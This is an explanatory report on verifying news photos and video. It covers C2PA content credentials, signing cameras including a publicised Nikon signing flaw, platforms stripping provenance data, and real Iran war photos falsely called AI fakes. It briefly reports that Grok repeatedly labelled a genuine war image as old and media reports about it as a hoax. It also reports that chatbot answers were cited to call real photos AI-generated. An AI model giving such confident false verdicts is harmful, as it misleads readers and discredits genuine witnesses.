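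Old footage with a false caption passes a watermark check. The night-vision pictures that supposedly showed Thai soldiers planting bombs were real recordings from elsewhere, so they would not be expected to carry a watermark. A reverse image search exposed them. This search takes about as long as a watermark check, and a newsroom has to run both because each finds fakes that the other can't.

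## Content credentials and cameras that sign

Content credentials can, at least in principle, help a bystander prove that a genuine clip came from a camera, because a camera can attach a signed record to a file just as an image generator can. A watermark can help expose generated media, but it can't provide this proof. The standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to a guide from IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

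### How the record works

The standard itself, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and an explanatory paper from C2PA (2025) describe what a phone does when it takes a signed photo:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as the camera model and the time. At least one has to describe how the file came about, for example that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a hash of the photo, a long number that comes out completely different if a single pixel changes, and stores it as another statement.
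3. It puts the hashes of all the statements into a list, which the standard calls the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is.

Software that reads the file repeats the calculations and checks whether the authority is on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. A forger has to get past all of these checks.

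| What somebody changes | What the reader's software finds |
|---|---|
| One pixel of the photo | The photo no longer matches its hash |
| The recorded time | That statement no longer matches its hash in the claim |
| The recorded time and its hash in the claim | The signature no longer fits the claim |
| Anything, then signs it again with their own key | The signature fits, but no trusted authority vouches for the signer |
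| Nothing, but deletes the whole record | There is nothing to check |

Before a product can get a trusted certificate, its maker has to give C2PA evidence that the product meets security requirements. The certificate records which security level the product reached. The signer is therefore normally a product or the company behind it, not a person. IPTC explains that publishers who want to put their own name to a file add a second signature with a separate certificate.

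### What happens after an edit

If somebody crops the photo, it no longer matches the camera's hash. Editing software that supports the standard first checks the camera's record and keeps it as part of the file's history. It then writes a new record listing the crop, the result of that check and a hash of the cropped photo, and signs the new record with its own key.

The reader can compare only the newest record with the picture. The camera's hash belongs to the unedited photo, which the reader usually doesn't have. So the reader has to rely on every program that edited the photo to have checked the file it opened properly and described its changes accurately.

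Software that doesn't support the standard may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the file. A mismatch is weak evidence of forgery, because a harmless resize also causes one. IPTC notes that the checking tools can't distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones.

### From a signature to a caption

A valid signature from a trusted signer proves that whoever holds the key signed this record, and that neither the record nor the content it covers has changed since. IPTC is clear that credentials make no statement about whether the content is factually accurate. Suppose a signed photo arrives with the caption "Soldiers fire on a crowd in Khartoum this morning". To accept the caption, a journalist needs several further premises:

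- Nobody has copied the key out of the camera.
- The camera signs only what its own sensor has just recorded.
- The camera was pointing at the scene and not at a picture of it.
- The scene was what the caption describes, and nobody staged it.

None of these follows from the mathematics of signatures. The first two depend on the manufacturer's engineering, the third needs an extra test, and the last is ordinary newsroom work. According to Google's help page, Google Photos can display "Media captured with a camera" next to "Info by Google LLC" on a photo taken with a Pixel 10. The second label matters as much as the first because it identifies Google as the source of the claim.

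### The flaw in Nikon's camera

A camera that signs its photos is supposed to sign only what its sensor has just recorded, but in 2025 Nikon's Z6III failed to meet this requirement. Nikon added signing in a firmware update on 27 August, and users could request a certificate through its cloud service and load it onto the camera (Nikon launch notice). About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

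PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture it had not taken. Horshack made a raw file on a second Z6III that had no certificate, then moved the memory card to the signing camera, which has a multiple exposure mode that can overlay a new photo on one already on the card. Horshack left the lens cap on, so the new photo was black, and chose the "Light" overlay, which keeps the brighter of the two pictures at each point. The result was the imported picture with a valid Nikon signature. It passed the online checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote the standard.

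Horshack then did the same with a wholly generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he encoded it in Nikon's raw format and grafted it onto a real raw file, so the camera accepted it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he never had to crack the cryptography.

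Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The pug picture still passed because the available checking tools didn't look up revoked certificates by default. It failed only when Horshack forced them to check. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud.

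Revocation also hurt honest users. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing photos could no longer serve as proof of provenance. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and Stout wrote in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* on 2 December 2026 that it had not returned. None of these reports describes anyone using the flaw to fool a newsroom.

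### Pixel phones, Sony cameras and pictures of screens

Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with its own camera app, which Google says has reached the highest security level that C2PA currently defines. The phone can also sign the time without a connection. Its secure hardware keeps a second clock, separate from the one the user can change, and sets it from a trusted source whenever the phone is online (Google, 2025). The clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

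Leica builds signing into several camera models, and Canon launched a signing system for news organisations in May 2026. Sony has offered its system to news organisations since 2023. On 2 December 2026 it opened the system to individual photographers, who need one of ten compatible cameras and a licence for $24.99 a year.

A forger who can't break into any of these devices can still use one to photograph a screen. If the screen shows a generated explosion, the device gives the photo a valid signature, because it did take that photo. The same method works for recycled footage, so a ten-year-old photo of another war, photographed off a good screen, gets a valid signature with today's date.

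Sony is the only one of these companies that advertises a test for this. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera records information that can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or an image on a screen. Stout adds that the result may be inconclusive in some conditions. Distance is probably one of them, since depth measurements generally get less accurate as it increases. It should be easy to tell a face across a table from a flat picture, but it may not be easy with smoke on the other side of a city.

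The invented figures below illustrate how much a depth test could help. Suppose 10% of genuine photos and 0.1% of fakes reach a newsroom with a valid camera signature. Genuine photos are then 100 times as likely as fakes to carry one. If photographing fakes on screens becomes common and 2% of fakes carry a signature, that ratio falls to 5. A depth test that caught nine in ten of those signed fakes, without rejecting genuine photos, would raise the ratio to 50 among photos that passed.

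The test can also mislead a newsroom about genuine security camera footage that somebody filmed off a monitor, like the recording of the Delhi explosion. The test would correctly detect a flat surface, and a signature would show only that a phone had recorded a monitor that day.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple announced its own system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The photographer has to switch it on, and it works only with the main camera. Apple (2026) divides the process into making a "digital negative" and developing it, as with film.

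The phone makes the negative by restarting the camera sensor in a special mode. The sensor signs the raw pixel values before the phone's software can alter them. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. The phone's security chip signs the few details that don't come from the sensor, such as the digital zoom. Horshack's trick should fail here because a picture on a memory card never passes through the sensor.

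The time comes from Apple's servers, not from a clock in the phone. The phone collects a signed time token from them every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The signed data include this token, which did not exist before the server issued it, so the photo can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which shows that the photo existed by then. If the tokens are from 2:02 and 2:16 p.m., the photo was taken between those times.

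An ordinary C2PA time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then. Apple's method uses two tokens to mark the earliest and latest times a photo could have been taken. In an internet shutdown like Iran's in 2026, those tokens could be weeks apart, and the photo could date from any day in between. A Pixel's clock would still give the minute, unless the battery had run out.

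A raw negative isn't viewable, so a photographer who wants to show it sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says nobody, including Apple, can look into. The servers check that the sensor and the phone belong together, do the minimum processing and add Apple's signature, which is the same on every reference image. The photographer also keeps the ordinary photo, and anything edited out of it is still visible in the reference image.

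Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can examine the software that develops the photos. He also quotes Apple as saying that, if the system fails, it can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. As with Nikon, revocation helps only if the software that displays a photo checks whether it has been revoked.

Gregory, of WITNESS, calls the system "a serious piece of engineering" and its capture method the most reliable yet. He helped develop an early capture app and C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He also credits Apple with separating trust in a photo from the identity of the photographer, and with planning how to respond to a failure.

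Gregory is more reserved about Apple's second safeguard. A private AI model scores whether the raw data look like the output of Apple's sensors, and if a series of photos from one camera drifts too far, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. He accepts that Apple keeps the model's workings secret, because publishing them would help attackers. But the score is only a probability, and a false alarm could lead Apple to revoke every reference image an honest photographer had made. He also notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photos of screens.

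InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor, Moving Provenance Trust Away* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit also raised the screen problem, objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and questioned whether identity checks were a suitable use for the feature. The screen problem is the most serious of these for newsrooms because the attack needs no technical skill. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports launch restrictions on the feature in China and the EU.

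### Apple's case against C2PA

9to5Mac noted that more than 500 companies had joined the C2PA initiative when Apple chose a different approach. Apple's main objection is that systems based on the standard attach their records after capture. A failure anywhere in the chain of edits can then compromise the result, and a viewer cannot tell.

This is largely right. C2PA's 2025 paper, which came out before Apple's, offers the partial answer that makers have to give evidence of their products' security. Vetting reduces the number of weak products but doesn't help a reader spot one that has failed. The Nikon signature was valid, and only a later discovery showed that it was worthless. A newsroom can avoid much of the problem by asking for the unedited file, because it then has to trust only the camera's record.

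Apple's criticism of time stamps is less fair. Apple writes that earlier systems took the time from the device's general operating system, but Google had described the Pixel's isolated clock a year earlier.

Apple also warns that C2PA can tie a photo to a device or person, which could endanger photographers. The risk depends on the product. Google says nobody can link photos from a Pixel 10 to each other or to the person who took them. A Sony report identifies whoever issued it, which suits a professional who wants the credit.

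C2PA can record what happened to a file in any company's software, while Apple's system doesn't record edits but provides an original for comparison. A picture editor at a news agency needs the edit history, but a journalist with a photo from a stranger would probably rather have the original, and could use the Pixel's record or Apple's.

### The people behind the camera

Linking photos can be dangerous even if no record contains a name. If two photos carry the same device certificate, and somebody posted one of them under their own name years ago, the police can work out who took the other.

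IPTC's guide says the standard allows people to remove sensitive details, such as the location, while keeping the rest of the record valid, but that few tools do this well. For now it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom strips out all existing credentials before publication and signs the file itself, including only what it is willing to vouch for. This protects the source, and the newsroom loses no information because its journalists have already seen the original record. But the audience can no longer check the camera's signature and has to trust the newsroom.

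Apple and Google have designed systems that can show that a phone captured a photo without revealing whose phone it was. The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted in the guide, therefore goes too far when he says that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. He is right about the rest of a newsroom's questions, because a newsroom can't learn from an anonymous signature how the photographer came to be there.

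A reference image also creates a privacy problem. If a witness blurs a protester's face in the ordinary photo, the reference image still shows the face. Sony says its system can share information about the edits without revealing the original.

People without signing cameras face a different risk. When Adobe's initiative published its founding paper, WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) warned that demands to "prove it's true" could become a weapon against vulnerable people. IPTC writes in its guide that it hopes missing credentials will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. That inference would be reasonable for pictures from a news agency that signs everything, but for amateur footage it would penalise people with older phones. WITNESS therefore has the better argument while few devices sign footage and platforms often remove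 the credentials.

### Capture apps

Human rights groups were working on signed capture long before phone makers offered it. About 15 years ago, people kept dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. Gregory recounts that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a secure software developer, responded by building the tools that became ProofMode, an app that captures photos and videos with supporting evidence. They argued for an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera and talked to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017.

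The International Bar Association launched a similar app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015 to collect evidence for use in court. The app records the time and location with each photo or video and sends a copy to a secure archive, so that lawyers can later show that nobody has altered it. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity after lawyers presented photos taken with the app. The massacres took place in 2012, before the app existed, so the photos could only document traces such as mass graves.

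The technology suited that case well because the people taking the photos were working with lawyers, had installed the app beforehand and were prepared to explain in court what they had done. A passer-by who films an explosion uses whatever camera opens fastest, and has usually not installed a signing app or planned to testify.

Small developers also have trouble getting onto the list of trusted signers. If an app signs with a key made on the user's own phone, checking software can confirm that the hashes and signature are correct and still report the signer as untrusted. This has happened with ProofMode photos. In comments on EU rules for labelling AI content, WITNESS (2026) calls C2PA's system a "gated ecosystem". Some gate is necessary, because without one any forger could be a trusted signer. A newsroom that knows the source can still use an untrusted signature, for example to confirm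 that a file hasn't changed since the source sent it.

### Signed capture and the five questions

First Draft's checklist shows how much work a valid signature leaves for the newsroom.

| Question | What signed capture can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the original? | The file is as the camera signed it | Whether the camera was filming a screen |
| Who made it? | Which product signed, and sometimes a named person or organisation | Who was holding the camera, if the record is anonymous |
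| Where? | Coordinates, if the camera recorded them | Whether the coordinates are right |
| When? | A time from a secure clock, or limits on either side | When the scene took place, if the camera was filming a screen |
| Why? | Nothing | Everything |

The time of signing is the most useful information in a content credential. A photo with a trustworthy signature from 2021 can't show an event in 2026, so a newsroom can reject a false caption without finding an earlier copy online.

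A signature is weaker evidence of where footage was filmed, because a camera gets its coordinates from satellite signals, which someone with the right equipment can imitate. Apple's system doesn't rely on location, which Gregory counts in its favour because location data can be inaccurate and can expose the photographer. Journalists would still match the scene to a map, and a signature would make that match stronger evidence. If a camera had signed the Evin clip and the newsroom could rule out that it had filmed a screen, the match with the prison gate would have been good evidence that the camera had been there.

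### Which systems cover video

Most amateur footage is video, but companies have mostly started with still photos.

| System | Photos | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel | Every photo from the Pixel 10's camera app | Announced in May 2026 for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 |
| Sony | Anyone with a licence and a compatible camera | News organisations only, since March 2026 |
| Apple Reference Image | Main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Apple describes only photos |
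| Nikon | Suspended since September 2025 | None while the service is suspended |

The Pixel matters most for amateur footage. Google planned to release signed video within a few weeks of announcing it, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). Capture apps offered signed video earlier. Truepic, which makes one, says the first authenticated video from its app appeared on YouTube in October 2024. The C2PA standard also covers live streams, but in July 2026 IPTC knew of no service using that feature in production.

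Apple's design would be hard to extend to video, although Apple hasn't given this as its reason for leaving video out. A 4K frame has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 12 bits per pixel the raw data take up about 12 megabytes a frame, or 22 gigabytes a minute at 30 frames a second. Few witnesses could upload that much to Apple's servers from the scene of an attack. The Pixel avoids this problem by signing the finished file, which is much smaller, but the signature then depends on the phone's own processing.

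None of this helps with footage from fixed security cameras. C2PA works with ONVIF, a standards group for security cameras, but the products described above are all phones, apps and handheld cameras. The people who made the Evin clip imitated security camera footage, which nobody would have expected to carry a signature.

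## How often marks and credentials reach a newsroom

Few clips from the public reach a newsroom with a camera's signature. Most phones don't sign video, and most ways of sharing it remove any signature. Invisible watermarks in generated media survive sharing more often, so newsrooms can more easily show that some clips are fake than that a clip is genuine.

### From the phone to the newsroom

Suppose a witness films an explosion on a phone that signs video. Whether the signed record survives depends on how the file travels.

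| Step | What happens to the file | The signed record |
|---|---|---|
| The witness sends it as an ordinary WhatsApp video | The app compresses it | Lost, or no longer matches |
| The witness sends it as a document instead | Nothing | Intact |
| A friend posts the video on YouTube | YouTube makes new versions for streaming | Usually lost |
| A journalist downloads the post | The journalist gets one of YouTube's versions | Usually nothing to read |
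| A journalist records the post off a screen | The journalist makes a new file | Lost |

According to Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source*, YouTube generates two new files from an uploaded video and discards the one the user submitted. A journalist who saves it with the common tool yt-dlp gets the third version of the video.

The re-encoded video no longer matches the camera's hash, so the platform would have to sign a new record, as editing software does after a crop.

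Credentials can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. When The Decoder tested Sora, OpenAI's video tool, the download button saved a clip with its credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the same clip without them.

Some invented numbers show how these losses combine. If phones sign 5% of witnesses' clips and 10% of clips arrive as the original file, about five clips in 1,000 reach the newsroom with a usable signature. If journalists ask every witness for the original and half of them send it, that rises to 25 in 1,000. In either case, a missing signature would be almost no evidence that a clip is fake, because nearly all genuine clips would lack one.

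### Which devices sign

There seems to be no published figure for the share of phones in use that sign by default. The share is probably small, because Google sells far fewer phones than Apple or Samsung, and Apple's system is off by default.

Dedicated cameras have supported signing for longer. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But basic compact cameras typically lack the secure chips needed to protect a key, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, so a software update alone can't give them trustworthy signing.

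The closest available figure covers images submitted to an online AI-image checker rather than to newsrooms. Uravation, the Japanese company that runs the checker, analysed 31,734 checks and found C2PA records on 5.8% of the images, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026). Another 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People presumably use the checker on images they already suspect, and many of the C2PA records may come from image generators, so the share with a camera's signature could be much lower than 5.8%.

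The records were useful where they existed, because only 39.9% of images with a record of AI generation scored 70 or more when the checker judged them by appearance.

### What happened when people uploaded marked files

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a signed record from OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open, and the notice didn't mention AI.

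One video can show that a system fails but not how often. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms that autumn and found labels on 169 of them. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator's second audit, found in March 2026 that every platform except Instagram had improved.

In the most recent test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used an account with no earlier posts to upload 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms on 21 September. They checked for labels 24 hours later.

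| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI or altered |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61%, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

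Labelling has probably improved, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so their percentages don't form a reliable trend. Instagram's labelling rate rose enough between March and September to take seriously, even though the later test included only 17 files.

Many of the failures occurred because platforms read different kinds of metadata. IPTC compared the March results with the metadata in the files and concluded that Instagram was reading an older kind of photo metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't handle the version of C2PA that Google used. A file with a valid record could therefore get a label on one platform but not on another. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), but it still missed both OpenAI files in the September test.

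A platform can also read the record, display a label and then discard the record, leaving a journalist who downloads the post without a record to check. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could read. TikTok consistently added a C2PA record of its own label to downloaded files, which is a small step towards the re-signing that platforms would need to do.

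Files from only three of the ten tools contained SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A newsroom that downloads a suspicious post should still check for it, since it may be the only signal left. But newsrooms can't check for every company's mark. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

These tests all used generated media, not signed recordings from real cameras. The platforms would probably have removed a camera's credentials too, since they are stored in the file the same way as OpenAI's. Somebody should test this with a Pixel, because this case matters most to genuine witnesses.

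Labels were rarer on the kind of post a newsroom might investigate. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 deepfakes, defined broadly as generated or manipulated media that realistically and falsely appears authentic. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

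### Reconnecting a video to its record

A watermark often survives when metadata is lost, so it can point to a complete record stored elsewhere (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

Sony and Reuters have built a video system around this, which iMagazine's *Sony i Reuters łączą siły przed IBC 2026* (2026) describes:

1. A Sony PXW-Z300 camcorder writes a C2PA record into the video as it films.
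2. The video goes in short segments to a shared store, where editors can start work almost immediately.
3. A watermark in the video serves as a backup link to the record.
4. If a later step removes the metadata, software uses the watermark to restore the record.

The companies scheduled demonstrations for the IBC trade fair in Amsterdam in September 2026. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) reports their claim that the system maintains a trusted chain through editing, packaging and distribution. Neither report gives the watermark's survival rate, which a newsroom would need before relying on it.

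In Microsoft's report on media authentication, Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and digital fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder. High confidence required either a valid record that matched the file's content or a watermark that led to such a record in storage.

The hash in a restored record belongs to the original video, so a compressed copy will never match it. If a forger managed to copy the watermark onto a different video, that video would lead to the same genuine record. A journalist therefore has to compare the copy with the stored original, or at least with a preview image. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show such previews.

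The Sony and Reuters system also starts with a professional camcorder. It would help verify a passer-by's clip only if the phone added the watermark and someone stored the record before the clip started circulating.

### Signing the news and checking what the public sends

Most newsroom projects with content credentials concern the newsroom's own output. The BBC had good reason to want this, because in April 2022 a fake BBC report blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas. Laura Ellis of the BBC told IBC, which runs the Amsterdam fair, that all the broadcaster could do was "tweet denials".

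Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched content credentials in July 2026 with help from the BBC's research department and its international charity, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). Suspilne says readers can open a window marked "cr" on an image to see who published it and what changes were made. The broadcaster uses two certificates, one for the record of origin and edits and another that identifies Suspilne as the publisher. CEETV reports that the supplier provided both for free.

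ABU, the Asia-Pacific broadcasters' union, listed Dmytro Khilchenko, the Suspilne board member responsible for production and technology, as a speaker at the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺 [Kodera], 2026), a report on the summit, argues that people once expected the signatures in content credentials to help them spot fakes, but that the task now is to work out how to sign what is real.

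That is a sensible aim for a broadcaster whose name people forge, because it can sign everything it publishes. But the publisher's signature doesn't authenticate the footage inside a report. If the BBC had signed a report containing the fake Evin Prison clip, the signature would still have been valid, because it would have shown only that the BBC published the report. A signature also wouldn't help viewers who saw the report on a platform that removes signatures.

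Checking incoming material for signatures is less developed. Kodera reports that more of the photos reaching broadcasters now carry C2PA records, as more cameras support them, but gives no figure. Many of these photos may come from professionals. Preserving the records is harder with video. Adobe Premiere can do it, but specialist news-editing tools don't, and a station's servers and encoders need to support the records too. Kodera says work is still needed to measure how many credentials survive a newsroom's own workflow.

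IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025) says that broadcasters in a 2025 trial couldn't yet carry credentials through the whole chain and used a separate tool to sign the images again. By April 2026, according to IPTC, CBC/Radio-Canada could produce a video with a verified chain from a Sony camera through Premiere to the publisher's signature. The video was about a conference and was made to demonstrate the technology. The news agency AFP doesn't expect to finish a prototype for signing news video until the first quarter of 2027 (久遠 (2026), *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携*).

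### What the law requires

The EU and California have both passed laws about marking generated media, but they place different duties on platforms and camera makers.

| Who | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide AI generators | Machine-readable marks, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones | Hidden disclosures from 2 August 2026 |
| Large platforms | Labelling is a recommended way to reduce risk, not a direct duty | Detect and disclose standard records from 1 January 2027 |
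| Camera and phone makers | No duty under Article 50 of the AI Act | Hidden disclosures on new devices from 1 January 2028 |

A 2026 amendment to the EU's marking rule, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, gave generators already on the market before 2 August four extra months to comply. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the deadline as 2 December. The September upload test came before that deadline, so more files may carry marks now. Companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

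Article 50(4) separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which could cover many of the people who post fakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels as one option.

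California's platform rule could matter more to newsrooms. It became law in October 2025 as part of AB 853, which also postponed the state's earlier AI transparency law to August 2026. The rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms with more than 2 million monthly users, according to Orrick (2025). It forbids them from knowingly removing standard provenance records where keeping them is technically feasible. Much may depend on what "technically feasible" means for a platform that re-encodes every video.

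The camera rule is the only one of these that would directly increase the supply of signed amateur footage. According to National Law Review, manufacturers will have to give users the option of a hidden disclosure and embed it by default. But the rule applies only to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, and people keep phones for years, so many witnesses will still be filming on phones that don't sign footage for some time after that.

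## Genuine footage called fake, and signals that conflict

When somebody challenges genuine footage, the person who filmed it usually has no camera signature to support it. During the 2026 war in Iran, people used images that looked like forensic evidence to claim that real photos were fake, and the photographers and their publishers had to respond with whatever evidence they had.

When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, people called authentic photos fake, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh wrote for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). The fact-checkers had expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions, but they found none.

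### The heatmaps of Niloofar Square

Erfan Kouchari took his disputed photos after the strike on Niloofar Square, in eastern Tehran, on 1 March 2026. He was working for the Student News Network, a state-affiliated outlet, and the Telegraph and the Guardian later published his pictures. Soon after the photos began to circulate, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist concluded that they were "very likely all AI-generated images". The user posted answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, along with coloured overlays of the photos, which the user called heatmaps.

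A forensic heatmap colours each part of a picture according to some measurement, so that irregular areas, such as the edge of a pasted figure, stand out. For their article on the war, anlen and Alimardani showed the heatmaps to two specialists. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the verification group MeVer, said the heatmaps didn't highlight any meaningful flaw. İlke Demir, who runs a start-up that works on the origins of content, believed that AI had made the heatmaps themselves. She pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map".

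Demir's view is an expert's impression, not a test result. But how the user made the heatmaps hardly matters, because nobody could tell what they measured. Anyone can put such an overlay on a real photo as easily as on a fake, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Kouchari replied on Instagram on 2 March with pairs of pictures that he labelled "Original" and "Edited". Both versions showed a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in the same positions, but one had flat, natural light and the other was heavily processed. The pairs explained well why the published photos looked artificial, but they were weaker evidence that a camera had recorded the scene, since a forger could also make a flat version and a dramatic one. The raw files would have been stronger evidence, but Kouchari wrote in his caption that even those wouldn't convince his accusers. The post had 615 likes when he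 deleted it.

The pictures by the second photographer, Hamid Vakili, were the best defence against the claim of fakery, because a forger would have needed two sets that agreed. The two sets showed different victims at the same place, and the photo library Alamy credited both men by name. Anyone could have found Vakili's pictures, but people who already distrusted state-affiliated media had little reason to look. They had grounds for that distrust, because security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January and the state's media had not documented those deaths as carefully as it documented the victims of foreign strikes.

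### A screenshot of an Instagram post

On 9 March, Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. The New York Times published the photo, and that day an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute accused the paper of publishing a fabricated image. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the supposed signs of fabrication were uniform noise across the crowd, unusually clean values around the fountain, and flags spread so evenly that they might have been copied and pasted.

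One of the institute's tests was error level analysis, which can reveal pasted regions from their compression history. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, a newsletter from Indicator, noted that the institute ran at least some of its analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with Instagram's buttons and text still around the photo. A screenshot turns everything on the screen into one new picture, which removes most traces of earlier editing. The brightest areas in the analysis result then tend to be sharp details such as flags and lettering.

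The institute also posted a "normal map", which in 3D graphics records which way each point of a surface faces so that software can work out how light falls on it. When someone makes one from a flat photo, the software merely converts changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The institute could have discovered the problem by running the same tests on a screenshot of an undisputed photo. If similar patterns had appeared there, they could not have been evidence of fabrication.

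Two days later, Nicole Taylor, a Times spokesperson, named the photographer, gave the date and explained that the analysis had used a reposted copy. She addressed her statement to the institute and to three commentators who had spread the accusation. PolitiFact also called the photo authentic.

Taylor's explanation refuted the analysis, but she mostly offered the paper's assurance that the photo itself was genuine. That assurance deserves far more trust than the claim of an obscure X account, because the Times has named someone who was there and has a reputation to lose. Khamooshi's original file, or other shots from the same minutes, would have given outsiders something to check. Some accusers also claimed that the photo dated from 2020, which they could have proved by producing a copy from before March 2026.

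The institute's first post drew more than 600,000 views. The institute later deleted the posts that called the photo fabricated, but by then screenshots of the analysis had spread on Instagram and among Iranians abroad. According to anlen and Alimardani, the false analysis reached a far larger audience than any correction would. They are probably right, although they give no audience figures for the corrections, and not everyone who sees a post believes it.

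People had reason to ask whether a news photo from Iran was real. In the same month, after journalists became suspicious of pictures from an agency called SalamPix, DW admitted that AI-generated images of Iran had fooled several news organisations, including DW. Chatbots could also mislead readers who asked them. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how, for hours, Grok's replies kept labelling one image from the war as old and media reports about it as a hoax.

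### Does it pay to call real evidence fake?

Strangers made the accusations in both of these cases. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) reports that social media accounts also called a genuine press conference by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a deepfake. Researchers, however, have mostly studied cases in which politicians call the evidence against themselves fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit politicians might get from this the "liar's dividend".

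*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five online experiments on the effect of calling a real scandal fake, run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians made an embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement played on general uncertainty about what is real, and another blamed political opponents.

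The table shows how much these statements raised support for the politician compared with no response. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' answers varied.

| Evidence | Statement about uncertainty | Statement blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Written report, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
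| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

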